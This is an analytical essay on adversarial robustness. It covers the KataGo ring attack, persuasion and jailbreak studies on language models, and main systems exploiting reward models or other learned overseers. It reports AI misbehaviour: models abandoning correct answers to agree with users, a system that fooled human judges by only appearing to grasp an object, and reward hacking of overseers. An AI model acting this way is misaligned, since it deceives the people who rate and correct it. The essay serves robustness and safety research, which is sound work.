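In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random parameters and learned from its own moves in games against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they did not use its parameters or gradient.

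The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and after that this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. A new adversary, trained the same way against the repaired program, found a much more serious fault.

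The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. For most of a lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99%, and it often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

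The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several other Go programs.

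### Why the ring causes the error

David Wu, who created KataGo, offers an explanation in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, an online post about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours. A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass partial totals from stone to stone. For example, if it has counted three liberties to the east and the next stone adds one, the total passed on is four. This works for a group that branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties several times and overestimates how safe the group is.

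The evidence supports part of this account. The error disappears in many of the misjudged positions if one edits the board to break the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded. Wu estimates that large, dangerous rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games. A counting rule that ignores them is therefore right more than 99.9% of the time, so self-play does little to push the network toward a more complicated rule. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation is broadly right, though he said the details might be wrong.

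To test whether convolution was to blame, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. By their estimate, it reaches the level of top human players with 32,768 visits per move. After further training against this program, the ring adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. So convolution can't be the whole cause, and the rarity of such positions in self-play is now the more likely cause.

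### Three attempts to repair it

The transformer was one of three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested. Another was KataGo's own repair. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions with dangerous rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but retrained versions beat the repaired networks. The remaining defence was a contest of nine rounds, in which Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The win rates, including one for an attack described below and two reported in *Beyond the Board*, a post about the same work, were:

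| Go program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, repaired, December 2023 | New ring variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | The same | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, repaired, May 2024 | Another ring variant | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
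| The same | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring variant | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary almost never won once KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Defending against any one known attack also took little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if someone finds a faster way to produce them.

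KataGo learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. The rings vary in size, position and the shape of the group inside, but human players find them all about equally easy to handle. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer explains that ring fights, like ordinary fights, come in an astronomically large number of variations. Self-play covers ordinary fights well, but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings.

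The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones as if it could then take one back. But a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a dead group of the adversary's becomes alive. KataGo trained with this rule and receives the forbidden moves as an input. According to the same developer, however, its predictions in these positions don't change under another version of the rule. The version makes no difference in almost all positions, and the network seems to have learned to ignore it.

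### What Go adds to the evidence from pictures

Researchers judge image classifiers against human perception, but one can always question that standard because the network may have detected a real pattern that people miss. In Go, the adversary plays legal moves that anyone can see, and the rules decide who won. KataGo's estimate is clearly wrong when it puts its chance of winning at 99% just before it loses the decisive group.

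KataGo's weakness still resembles reliance on non-robust features. If Wu is right, its way of counting liberties works very well in the games it trained on but fails when an opponent deliberately creates the rare position where it doesn't apply.

KataGo's blind spot weakens the argument that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions. Training compared KataGo's estimates with the results of a vast number of games, but it could correct only errors that came up often enough to matter. Playing to win did not expose the blind spot, because in self-play the opponent has it too. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to favour robustness, since a better player should be harder to beat and nothing forces a trade-off between ordinary strength and resistance to attack.

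*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies a similar test to models that predict the next move in a board game. It searches for move sequences that lead a model to predict an illegal move, so the rules again determine what counts as an error. Also training the models to track the board state brought almost no improvement.

But Go isn't a perception task, and KataGo's weakness is less widespread than an image classifier's. An ordinary classifier has an adversarial example right next to almost every picture, while KataGo misjudges a rare family of positions that an opponent has to steer the game toward over many moves. That family was also harder to find. Training the ring adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo itself, whereas a few gradient steps are enough to fool an undefended classifier.

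Nobody has run the same test on a human champion, because the search would need to play as many games as it required against a frozen copy of the champion. Commenters on *Go has been un-solved* discussed how the chess player Magnus Carlsen would fare. The post's author expected such a search to find flaws in his play, but none that a generally weak player could exploit. That seems right for the ring attack in Go, since people can easily tell novices how to defend against it, but it remains a guess about human skill in general.

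KataGo is also superhuman only at Go. FAR AI left open the possibility that systems that are both general and as capable as people will be robust, even if neither property is enough alone. The assistants that Jia and colleagues tested in 2026 are far more general than KataGo, but an attacker without access to their internals could still change how they described most of the pictures.

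## Language models' knowledge and safety behaviour under the same kind of search

A language model can answer factual questions correctly and decline harmful requests, so researchers could attack both abilities in the same system. They have mostly attacked one or the other, using different models and methods, so the published success rates aren't directly comparable.

### What a fair comparison needs

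*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker's capability in terms of knowledge of the model, limits on changes to the input, and computing effort. A fair comparison of knowledge and safety behaviour would use one model and keep all three equal, since access to the gradient and a longer search both make an attack stronger.

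The limits on changes are the hardest to match. Image attackers work within a perturbation budget, but attackers of language models can usually enter any text. Tests of factual knowledge and safety both need some limit, because unrestricted rewriting can change a question's correct answer or turn a request the model should refuse into one it is allowed to answer.

Both tests should also start from the same level of reliability. An image classifier is easy to fool when the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the alternatives, and a language model that was unsure of its answer is probably easy to talk out of it. Comparing facts that a model gets right 60% of the time with requests that it declines 99% of the time would therefore favour the safety behaviour. Both tests also need an equally clear definition of failure, which is easy for an arithmetic problem but hard for a breach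 of policy.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for added text that makes a model solve a mathematics problem wrongly without changing the problem. Their main target was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Attacking R1 directly would have been slow, so they searched on a weaker model from the same developer, DeepSeek V3:

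1. Take a problem that V3 solves correctly.
2. Have another language model add distracting text and check that the problem still means the same.
3. Give the new version to V3, and have a judge model compare V3's answer with the known solution.
4. If V3 is still right, try again, up to 20 times.
5. Test the successful versions on R1.

The search fooled V3 on 574 of 1,618 problems (35%), and R1's answers to 114 of those altered problems were also marked wrong. When the researchers checked R1's failures by hand, only 60% of the altered problems had kept their original meaning, and R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those. About 55 of the 114 were therefore real errors, or roughly one in ten of the problems that had fooled V3.

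Rajeev and colleagues then picked three sentences that could be added to any problem: advice to save 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. They tried these on 225 new problems. R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as a failure if R1 got it wrong with any of the three sentences.

That comparison exaggerates the effect, because it gives R1 three chances to go wrong. Three independent attempts, each with an error rate of 1.5%, would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The results for single sentences are more informative. The advice about saving multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, and the suggested answer doubled it. The cat sentence seems to have had no effect on R1, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The suggested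 answer had the largest effect and was also the most relevant to the problem, since it proposed a number.

R1 looks far more robust here than an image classifier with 0% robust accuracy, but the attack on it was much weaker because it used the same three sentences for every problem. The 35% success rate against V3 is closer to a worst case, because that search adapted to each problem and to V3's answers. Some of the altered versions it produced probably changed the problem itself, so the true rate is lower.

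### Pressure to change a correct answer

Users can also just insist that a correct answer is wrong. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked the open model Qwen3-32B a question and then challenged it eight times without giving it any new evidence. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer. The model could run with or without written reasoning. When a correct first answer later turned wrong, which they call a flip, they had Qwen3-32B itself, in a separate step, read the reasoning and judge which answer it had reached:

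| Questions | Written reasoning | Flip rate | Reasoning still correct at the first flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, four options | On | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| General knowledge, four options | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| Academic and professional, up to ten options | On | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| Academic and professional, up to ten options | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| General knowledge, no options given | On | 25.4% | 55.1% |
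| School mathematics | On | 4.3% | 32.0% |

Outside mathematics, in about half of the flips with reasoning on, the model worked out the correct answer and then gave a different one. For example, when asked where in the throat tonsil tissue is found, the model first answered correctly. After the reply "Are you sure?", it reached the same option again in its reasoning but gave a different answer. Li and colleagues found that in 84% of the cases where a wrong answer followed correct reasoning, the correct letter was still the most probable answer immediately after the reasoning.

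These failures are hard to count as failures of knowledge, because the model still had the fact and could derive it under pressure. It agreed with the user anyway, which is a matter of conduct. The percentages are lower with reasoning switched off, but that doesn't prove the knowledge disappeared in those cases, because the model then had no separate reasoning in which the correct answer could still appear. The estimates are also rough. The 50.7% could plausibly be anything from 39% to 62%, and the results for two other models are based on few flips.

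Reasoning seems to make answers more stable. Turning it on cut Qwen3-32B's flip rate by more than half on both sets of questions that Li and colleagues tested with and without it. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that eight of nine reasoning models stuck to correct answers significantly better than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without this kind of reasoning. The differences were small to moderate, at 0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations. The low flip rate on school mathematics is consistent with this, because a model can recompute a sum but may have no independent way to check where tonsils are.

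### The same persuasion on facts and on safety

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, come closest to a direct comparison. They used 1,300 multiple-choice questions about academic and professional knowledge and 946 about safety. Each safety question had one safe option. If a model first chose the correct or safe option, they sent it three messages arguing for a wrong one and asked the question again after each message. They repeated this with seven kinds of message, including appeals to logic, authority or emotion, and plain repetition.

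GPT-4o answered 55.85% of the knowledge questions correctly at first and 27.32% after three messages, so it abandoned about half of its correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, abandoned 97% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell from 37.38% to 1.25%. Llama's accuracy on the safety questions after the same treatment was 4.21%. Tan and colleagues conclude that safety answers were generally more resilient than factual ones, but they also found open models especially easy to mislead on safety.

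This is evidence against the idea that facts are automatically harder to change than safety behaviour. The design's strengths are that the same models faced the same kinds of message in the same format, and that a program could score every answer. But the starting points differed. GPT-4o got barely more than half of the knowledge questions right, so some of its correct answers were probably guesses that were easy to overturn. The messages may also have differed in quality, because the language models that wrote them sometimes refused to argue for unsafe options and the researchers had to edit some by hand.

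Choosing the safe option in a multiple-choice test also isn't the same as acting safely. A model could choose it and still comply with a harmful request, or choose a wrong option and refuse the request. The experimenters wrote all their messages in advance, so the results describe a typical attempt at persuasion rather than the most damaging one.

### More time to reason

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on mathematics and safety policies. They varied how much the models reasoned before answering and used many of the same attacks on both.

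In the mathematical tasks, the attacker controlled a passage that the model had instructions to ignore, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct result plus one, or seven times the correct result. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of any given strength, the success rate tended towards zero as the model did more reasoning. More reasoning also helped against a gradient-based attack in nearly all tasks, though that attack was still quite effective when the attacker had enough freedom.

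More reasoning made the models safer in some tests but not in others. It helped them resist 35 known attacks combined with 60 harmful requests. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to cause a violation at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, although the three levels in between hardly differed. But an automated attacker that could adapt its attempts succeeded within a few tries at every level.

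The mathematical tasks don't really test knowledge, because a model has to work out the correct result before it can answer with seven times that result. The attack tests whether the model follows its instructions or the attacker's, which is a matter of conduct, as safety behaviour is. These results therefore don't show that reasoning protects knowledge better than it protects safety behaviour.

Zaremba and colleagues also tested compliance with some of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, chosen because their violations were indisputable. As with the sums, attacks succeeded less often as reasoning increased. So the clarity of the task seems to be what mattered in these experiments.

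More reasoning doesn't always make a model more robust. For a given reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long, apparently because it got stuck in unproductive loops. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also become more robust with more reasoning, but that the effect reverses when the intermediate steps are accessible, probably because those steps can contain material the model leaves out of its final answer. The definition of failure therefore has to specify whether the reasoning counts. If it did, Qwen3-32B would do better on the factual questions, while a model tested on safety could do worse.

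### Reasoning about a corrupted picture

Zaremba and colleagues saw much less improvement with pictures. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, point out that perturbed pictures fooled a version of o1 46% of the time to begin with and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning. They argue that reasoning helps only if the model can interpret the attacked input well enough to apply its instructions to it, which requires training data with similar content.

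To test this, they gave vision-language models 200 pictures with perturbations of up to 16/255, made on other models. Three of the models had a similar design but different amounts of adversarial training. Each model answered with and without writing out its reasoning:

| Model | Adversarial training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures, without → with reasoning | Accuracy on perturbed pictures, without → with reasoning |
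|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

The last two models chose among 1,000 classes instead of 30, so their scores aren't comparable with the others. Within each row, though, reasoning helped less on perturbed pictures than on unaltered ones for every model except the two adversarially trained ones, which kept the full benefit.

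The pattern fits the explanation, but the evidence is weaker than McDonald and colleagues suggest. They stress that only the adversarially trained models improved significantly on perturbed pictures. However, the adversarially trained FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 gained 9.5 points and the standard LLaVA-v1.5 gained 6.5, a difference of six pictures out of 200.

In another experiment, they ran PGD directly on the models with a very large budget of 64/255 and counted the steps until a model gave the attacker's chosen answer. More computation raised the average from 25 steps to 63 for the most robust model, but only from 6 to 7 for the least robust. The extra computation came from a longer prompt, which repeated what the picture really showed and told the model to trust the text over the picture. The prompt therefore supplied the correct answer as well as more to process, and only a robust model could make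 much use of it.

Reasoning can thus help a model with a written sum because a distracting sentence leaves the sum readable, so the model can calculate it again. This reason doesn't carry over to pictures, since a perturbed picture may already be corrupted before the reasoning starts, as Yuan and colleagues suggested for commercial assistants.

### When an unsafe answer counts as a failure

The automated attacker kept succeeding against OpenAI's models, but its score may overstate how often it broke their safety behaviour. The policy arguably allowed the models to answer many of the attacker's altered requests, yet the grading program judged each answer against the original harmful request. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the attacker's continued success to this mismatch. That's plausible for many of the successes, though the human testers, whose results expert judges reviewed, caused violations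 at every level of reasoning.

Image tests have a similar problem when an attacked picture no longer matches its label. The mathematics test had it too, because many of the altered problems had changed their meaning. Rajeev and colleagues could settle this by solving the altered problems themselves, but people who assess a response to a harmful request may still disagree after reading all of it.

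Schwinn and colleagues explain why safety is much harder to score than image classification. An image classifier fails when it names the wrong class, but a language model can produce text of any length, and many responses between a plain refusal and a clearly harmful answer sound willing but are vague or wrong. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are often only slightly better than guessing. Some tests also count copying protected text as a failure, even when developers never trained the model to avoid it, so the score partly measures what the developers wanted.

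The searches are less reliable too. PGD can change a pixel value gradually, but an attacker working with text must choose among separate words, so the gradient is a poorer guide. Schwinn and colleagues report that people still found more failures in language models than automated attacks did. An attack that can change an image without limit must fool the classifier, so researchers can use one to check that their method works, but they have no equally simple check for text. Low success rates against a language model, for facts or for safety, may therefore only reflect a poor search.

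### What stays intact after a failure

One argument for a real difference between knowledge and safety behaviour is that a model usually stays capable when its safety behaviour fails. It answers the harmful request in fluent and often accurate prose, so the attack seems to have removed the safety behaviour and left the knowledge intact.

Successful attacks leave the model's competence intact partly because of how people define success. Attackers want useful help, and graders look for an answer detailed enough to be harmful, so an attack that destroyed both the model's safety behaviour and its competence would count as a failure.

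The argument also compares the ability under attack with one that the attacker had good reason to preserve. Attacks on knowledge leave much intact too. An image classifier that mistakes a perturbed cat for a truck still recognises other cats, and R1 can still do mathematics after one misleading sentence. Half of the time, Qwen3-32B's reasoning still contained the fact that its answer got wrong. None of these attacks changes the model's parameters, so what it has learned is still there for the next input.

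A fair comparison would measure how far each kind of failure spreads. If the same added text made a model comply with hundreds of different harmful requests but made it wrong about only one fact, its safety behaviour would be more fragile than its knowledge in an important sense. That could well happen, because declining is a similar decision across many requests, while each fact is a separate thing to get wrong. It fits this idea that Rajeev and colleagues' three reusable sentences did little damage to R1's mathematics, but they didn't test the sentences on safety behaviour.

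### A controlled experiment

No published experiment seems to meet all the conditions for a fair comparison. Schwinn and colleagues suggest a useful starting point, which is to train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input. A program can then check whether an attack worked by looking for the key. The same idea could serve for a direct comparison:

1. Take an open model, so that the attacker can use the gradient. Train it to state a few hundred invented facts and to withhold a few hundred code words, with the same amount of training for each. Add a group of real facts that it already knew.
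2. Keep only the items on which the model is almost perfectly reliable without an attack.
3. For each fact, choose a wrong answer in advance. For each code word, the target is the code word itself.
4. Let the same search add up to 20 words to each question, without changing the question or including the target.
5. Record how often the search succeeds after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts.
6. Leave each successful addition in place, and test the model on other items from all three groups.

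If the search easily made the model reveal the code words but could not make it get either group of facts wrong, knowledge would be more robust than this kind of trained behaviour. If the search made the model get the invented facts wrong just as easily, but not the real ones, the amount or kind of training would matter more than whether the model had learned a fact or a rule. The last step would be to measure how far each failure spreads.

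Withholding a code word is much simpler than recognising a harmful request, and Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simplified tests can miss real threats. A second round could use a real but narrow rule, such as never printing certain insults, which a program can also check. If both rounds gave similar results, those results would be more likely to apply to ordinary safety behaviour.

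## What the evidence implies for the claim that knowledge is sturdier than values

Since nobody has run a fair comparison, the claim that knowledge is sturdier than values rests mainly on an argument about training. A system's values, in this argument, are whatever its choices aim at. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A false belief leads to failed predictions and plans, and training or experience then corrects it.
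2. A system with wrong values can predict and plan as well as any other, so nothing comparable corrects its values.
3. Traits that training corrects more reliably hold up better under optimisation pressure.
4. Knowledge therefore holds up better under optimisation pressure than values do.

Adversarial examples show that correction in training doesn't make knowledge robust to a deliberate search for errors. Training corrects a classifier on cats many times, yet a short search still finds an image that fools it.

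Even if the reply is right, it shows only that knowledge can be brittle after a lot of correction, and values could still be more brittle. To defend the claim that knowledge is sturdier, its supporters need to show a difference between knowledge and values that remains when someone deliberately searches for failures in both.

### Which errors training corrects

Training can correct an error only if the error turns up. Suppose a network gets one in a billion inputs wrong in some particular way and trains on 100 million inputs. The chance that this error appears at least once during training is about 10%. Errors that do turn up may be too rare to affect the average loss much, as dangerous rings probably were in KataGo's training.

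Training even pushes classifiers to use non-robust features, because doing so lowers the loss on ordinary photographs. The premise that training corrects false beliefs therefore holds only for beliefs that lead to wrong predictions on the training data, not for those that lead to wrong predictions only on other data.

Supporters of the claim can defend it well for some kinds of knowledge. Facts about the world are connected, so many tasks test the same fact. A system that added numbers wrongly would fail at bookkeeping, programming and physics, and each failure would push it towards the same correct rule. A faint pixel pattern isn't tested in this way, since non-robust features seem to help with little besides naming the class. On this view, image classifiers show only that narrow perceptual knowledge is brittle. The low rate at which Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers in school mathematics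 fits this view, though it could have other causes.

However, connections between facts don't always help. KataGo has to evaluate the safety of groups in practically every game, and it loses games when it gets this wrong. It still misjudged groups that formed rings. Using a piece of knowledge in many situations makes it sturdier only if those situations include the hard cases.

The premise that nothing comparable corrects wrong values is also too strong. People correct a model's conduct when they rate its answers and train it on the ratings. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith writes that models learn human concepts such as honesty early, from the text they train on, and that simple methods have then produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well to unfamiliar inputs. He thinks that if a model's misbehaviour counts as evidence that alignment is hard, its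 good behaviour should count as evidence that alignment is easy.

Carlsmith is right about average-case robustness. But a model's good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs doesn't show how it behaves on the worst input a search can find, just as an image classifier's high accuracy on unaltered images doesn't show how it performs on adversarial ones. He also notes that a model can know what honesty means without being motivated by it.

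All that remains of the claim is that knowledge and values are corrected by different sources. A bridge design with a wrong calculation can fail whether or not anyone is supervising the designer. A model that prefers flattering answers to sincere ones gets corrected only if people notice the flattery and rate it down. If they rate it up instead, training strengthens the wrong value.

### A wrong belief or a wrong goal

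An image classifier has no goals apart from the function it learned in training. So when it labels a picture of a cat "truck", nobody can find out whether it was trying to name the animal and failed, even though the label looks like a mistake about the world.

The network was trained for a low average loss on ordinary photographs, and it did well by that standard. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares it to a program that passes its tests. If the tests didn't capture what people wanted, the tests are at fault. On this reading, an adversarial example reveals a gap between the objective people used and the one they had in mind, which is a typical worry about values.

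We can describe the network as trying to name the object and holding a false belief about what trucks look like, or as correctly detecting patterns that go with trucks and naming those. Both descriptions fit its behaviour, so we can't tell from its answers alone which is right.

What counts as a cat also depends partly on human convention, especially in borderline cases, and a classifier has to learn that convention from examples people labelled. In that respect, the concept of a cat is more like a learned standard of good conduct than a belief about gravity. Adversarial examples in image classifiers are therefore weaker evidence against the claim that knowledge is sturdy than they first appear. They better support the claim that standards learned from human examples can be brittle.

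KataGo is a clearer case of failed knowledge, because it chooses moves to win and the rules of Go determine whether its estimate of its chances was right. If we excused its errors on the grounds that it was trained only to make accurate estimates in games against itself, similar reasoning would excuse any mistake that a learned system makes on unfamiliar inputs, and then no failure would count as a failure of knowledge.

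*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, groups several of these problems together as possible reasons why a model that does well on its training loss acts unsafely in a different setting. They include a change in the inputs, an adversary's worst-case prompt and a reward signal that doesn't match what people want. This grouping is sensible for someone trying to prevent harm, because all three come from the same gap between training and use.

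Safety behaviour also depends on knowledge, because a model has to recognise a harmful request in order to decline it. An attack that makes a harmful request look harmless can therefore get past the refusal without changing the model's values. A model can reduce this risk by declining whenever it is unsure, but it will then refuse many harmless requests. If it doesn't, its safety behaviour can fail through either poor recognition or weak motivation. This supports the conclusion that safety behaviour is more fragile than knowledge, but for a different reason from the one in the argument about training. It also means that evidence of brittle knowledge is not a reason to worry less about brittle values.

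### How search finds rare errors

Suppose a system proposes candidate plans and a learned evaluator scores them. For one candidate in 10,000, the evaluator makes a serious error and gives a bad plan a higher score than any good one. If the system draws N candidates independently and picks the one with the highest score, it ends up with a bad plan whenever at least one such error is among them. The probability of that is

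1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

Searching longer also finds better plans. The table shows both effects, assuming that the true quality of the good plans follows a bell curve and that the evaluator scores those plans correctly:

| Candidates, N | Chance that the top choice is an error | Average quality of the best good plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 standard deviations above the mean |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.5 |
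| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 4.4 |

The evaluator's error rate is the same in every row. The evaluator is reliable enough for many purposes with 10 candidates, but with 100,000 the system almost always chooses a bad plan. The last tenfold increase in search improves the best good plan by only half a standard deviation. To search 100,000 candidates with a 1% risk of choosing an error, the system would need an evaluator that makes such errors only once in ten million candidates.

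The example is pessimistic in assuming that every overrated bad plan outscores every good one. If an error raised a bad plan's score by only one or two standard deviations, the plan would rarely come first in a large search. Selection favours the largest errors, so an evaluator whose errors are all small is much safer than one that is usually exact but occasionally very wrong.

In another respect, the example is too optimistic, because its system draws candidates at random. An attacker who can use the gradient moves directly towards a high score and can find errors far rarer than one in 10,000.

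A system can also optimize less strongly against the evaluator. Suppose it draws 10,000 candidates and picks at random from the 100 with the highest scores. On average, one of those 100 is an error, so the chance of choosing a bad plan drops from 63% to about 1%. Average quality also drops, from 3.9 standard deviations above the mean to about 2.7.

A search for high-scoring plans is equally good at finding the evaluator's errors about facts and its errors about values. A planning system scores a plan a as v(m(a)), where m is a world model that predicts the plan's outcome and v is a function that rates how good that outcome is. The score can be too high because m predicts an outcome that won't happen, or because v overrates an outcome that will.

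### What a failed plan can teach

The two errors differ once the system carries out the plan. Suppose a warehouse robot tries to deliver as many parcels as possible in an hour. Its world model wrongly predicts that it can drive through a narrow gap between two shelves, so it expects to deliver 40 parcels. It gets stuck and delivers 10. The robot can learn from the shortfall of 30, which shows that its world model was wrong.

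Now suppose the world model is accurate, but the robot counts a parcel as delivered once it has scanned the parcel at the door. It scans 40 parcels and leaves 30 of them in the rain. It predicted a score of 40 and got 40, so it has no prediction error to correct. The customers know something went wrong, but the robot's score doesn't include their complaints.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers in this field call the robot's failure at the gap "model exploitation", meaning that the planner chooses actions that work only in its faulty model of the world. A common remedy is to alternate between planning and acting, so that each failed plan provides data for improving the model. A system that has to learn from a fixed set of old recordings can't alternate this way.

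Another remedy is to train several world models and distrust any plan they disagree about. This catches errors that only one model makes, but it works less well if models trained on similar data share their errors, as image classifiers often do.

This difference in feedback is the best reason to expect knowledge to be sturdier than values, but feedback can correct a belief only if the system carries out the plan, observes the result and can still learn afterwards. A model whose parameters no longer change after release may repeat the same error with every user. Some plans cause harm the first time they fail. Many beliefs concern things that a system never observes, such as whether a customer was happy with a parcel a year later, and a false belief of that kind can last as long as a wrong value.

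Correction may also be slow. An error rate of one in 10,000 gives about ten errors among 100,000 candidates. If each failed plan corrects only the error that caused it, the system has to fail about ten times before it chooses a good plan, whereas one failure may be enough if the system learns the general rule from it. KataGo's training on rings looks more like the slow case, because new variants kept beating repaired versions.

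Outside feedback can correct wrong values too. The customers can complain, and the robot's owner can change how it counts deliveries. That correction takes longer, and it works only if the owner recognises the problem and can still change the robot. The asymmetry is therefore real, but it comes from who can notice an error and act on it, so a belief that nobody can check has no advantage over a value that people check every day.

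Even if knowledge and values were equally brittle, their failures would often have different consequences. The robot with a false belief fails at its own aim, but the robot with a bad score achieves the wrong aim, so it leaves more parcels in the rain as it becomes more capable. False beliefs can also do serious harm, for example if a system misjudges a drug dose, but they don't usually help a system carry out a long plan against people's wishes.

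### Systems trained against a learned overseer

Developers can't rate every answer by hand, so they often train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then train another model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so this second round of training is a search for high scores.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* worries most about this arrangement. It calls the system that acts the main system and a system that helps to train or check it a helper. An exploitable main system with good aims need not be dangerous in itself, but an exploitable helper can spoil the aims of the system it trains. The essay gives its own subjective ratings for several methods:

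| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Oversight in which AI systems help people judge, for example through debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Extending an imitation model by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
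| Tools used only for auditing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive to fool the helper is high where doing so directly raises the main system's training score. Imitation is safer because the score rewards matching human examples, but it also limits the system to roughly human ability. An auditing tool gives no direct training signal. It still creates some incentive if developers change the training and try again after each failed audit, because the system then has several chances to pass by exploiting an error.

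The ratings are judgements, but they are based on failures that have happened. FAR AI reports that reward models used in language tasks give high scores to gibberish, even when developers keep updating them on new human ratings. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits the search much as choosing among the top 100 plans does. In another case, a system learned in training to fool human judges by only appearing to grasp an object.

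An overseer with human support can recover if people notice the problem in time. But even an unsophisticated system under training may find the overseer's errors faster than people can correct them. FAR AI's Go adversaries began to win decisively against the original KataGo after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's training time, and against a repaired version after 6%.

The reward model also makes knowledge and values harder to separate. It predicts what people would approve of, so a high score for gibberish is an error in its knowledge of people. Training the main system on these scores then turns the error into something the system aims at. If such errors are common, weak learned knowledge is one cause of bad values, and comparing the two as separate traits misses part of the problem.

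An imperfect reward model can still produce a good system, because it only has to push the main system towards good behaviour during training, and the main system may never come across the gibberish. Whether it does depends on how far training moves the system and how strictly developers limit that movement. The danger grows with optimisation pressure, as in the example with 100,000 candidates.

In 2023, FAR AI gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a large scale), a 45% chance that someone would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that no one ever would. It counted the problem as solved if attackers couldn't in practice cause a catastrophe, even if smaller attacks still succeeded. These estimates imply an 80% chance that developers will have to train the first transformative systems with exploitable helpers.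 FAR AI therefore favours work on methods that stay safe even when a helper fails.

The numbers are guesses, and FAR AI sees reason for hope in the history of cryptography. Codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for centuries. The Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor from 2001 has withstood intense scrutiny. Defenders can succeed after many failures if a sound method exists. However, nobody can state what people value as exactly as cryptographers can state what their ciphers must protect.

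### Reliability on the inputs that arise

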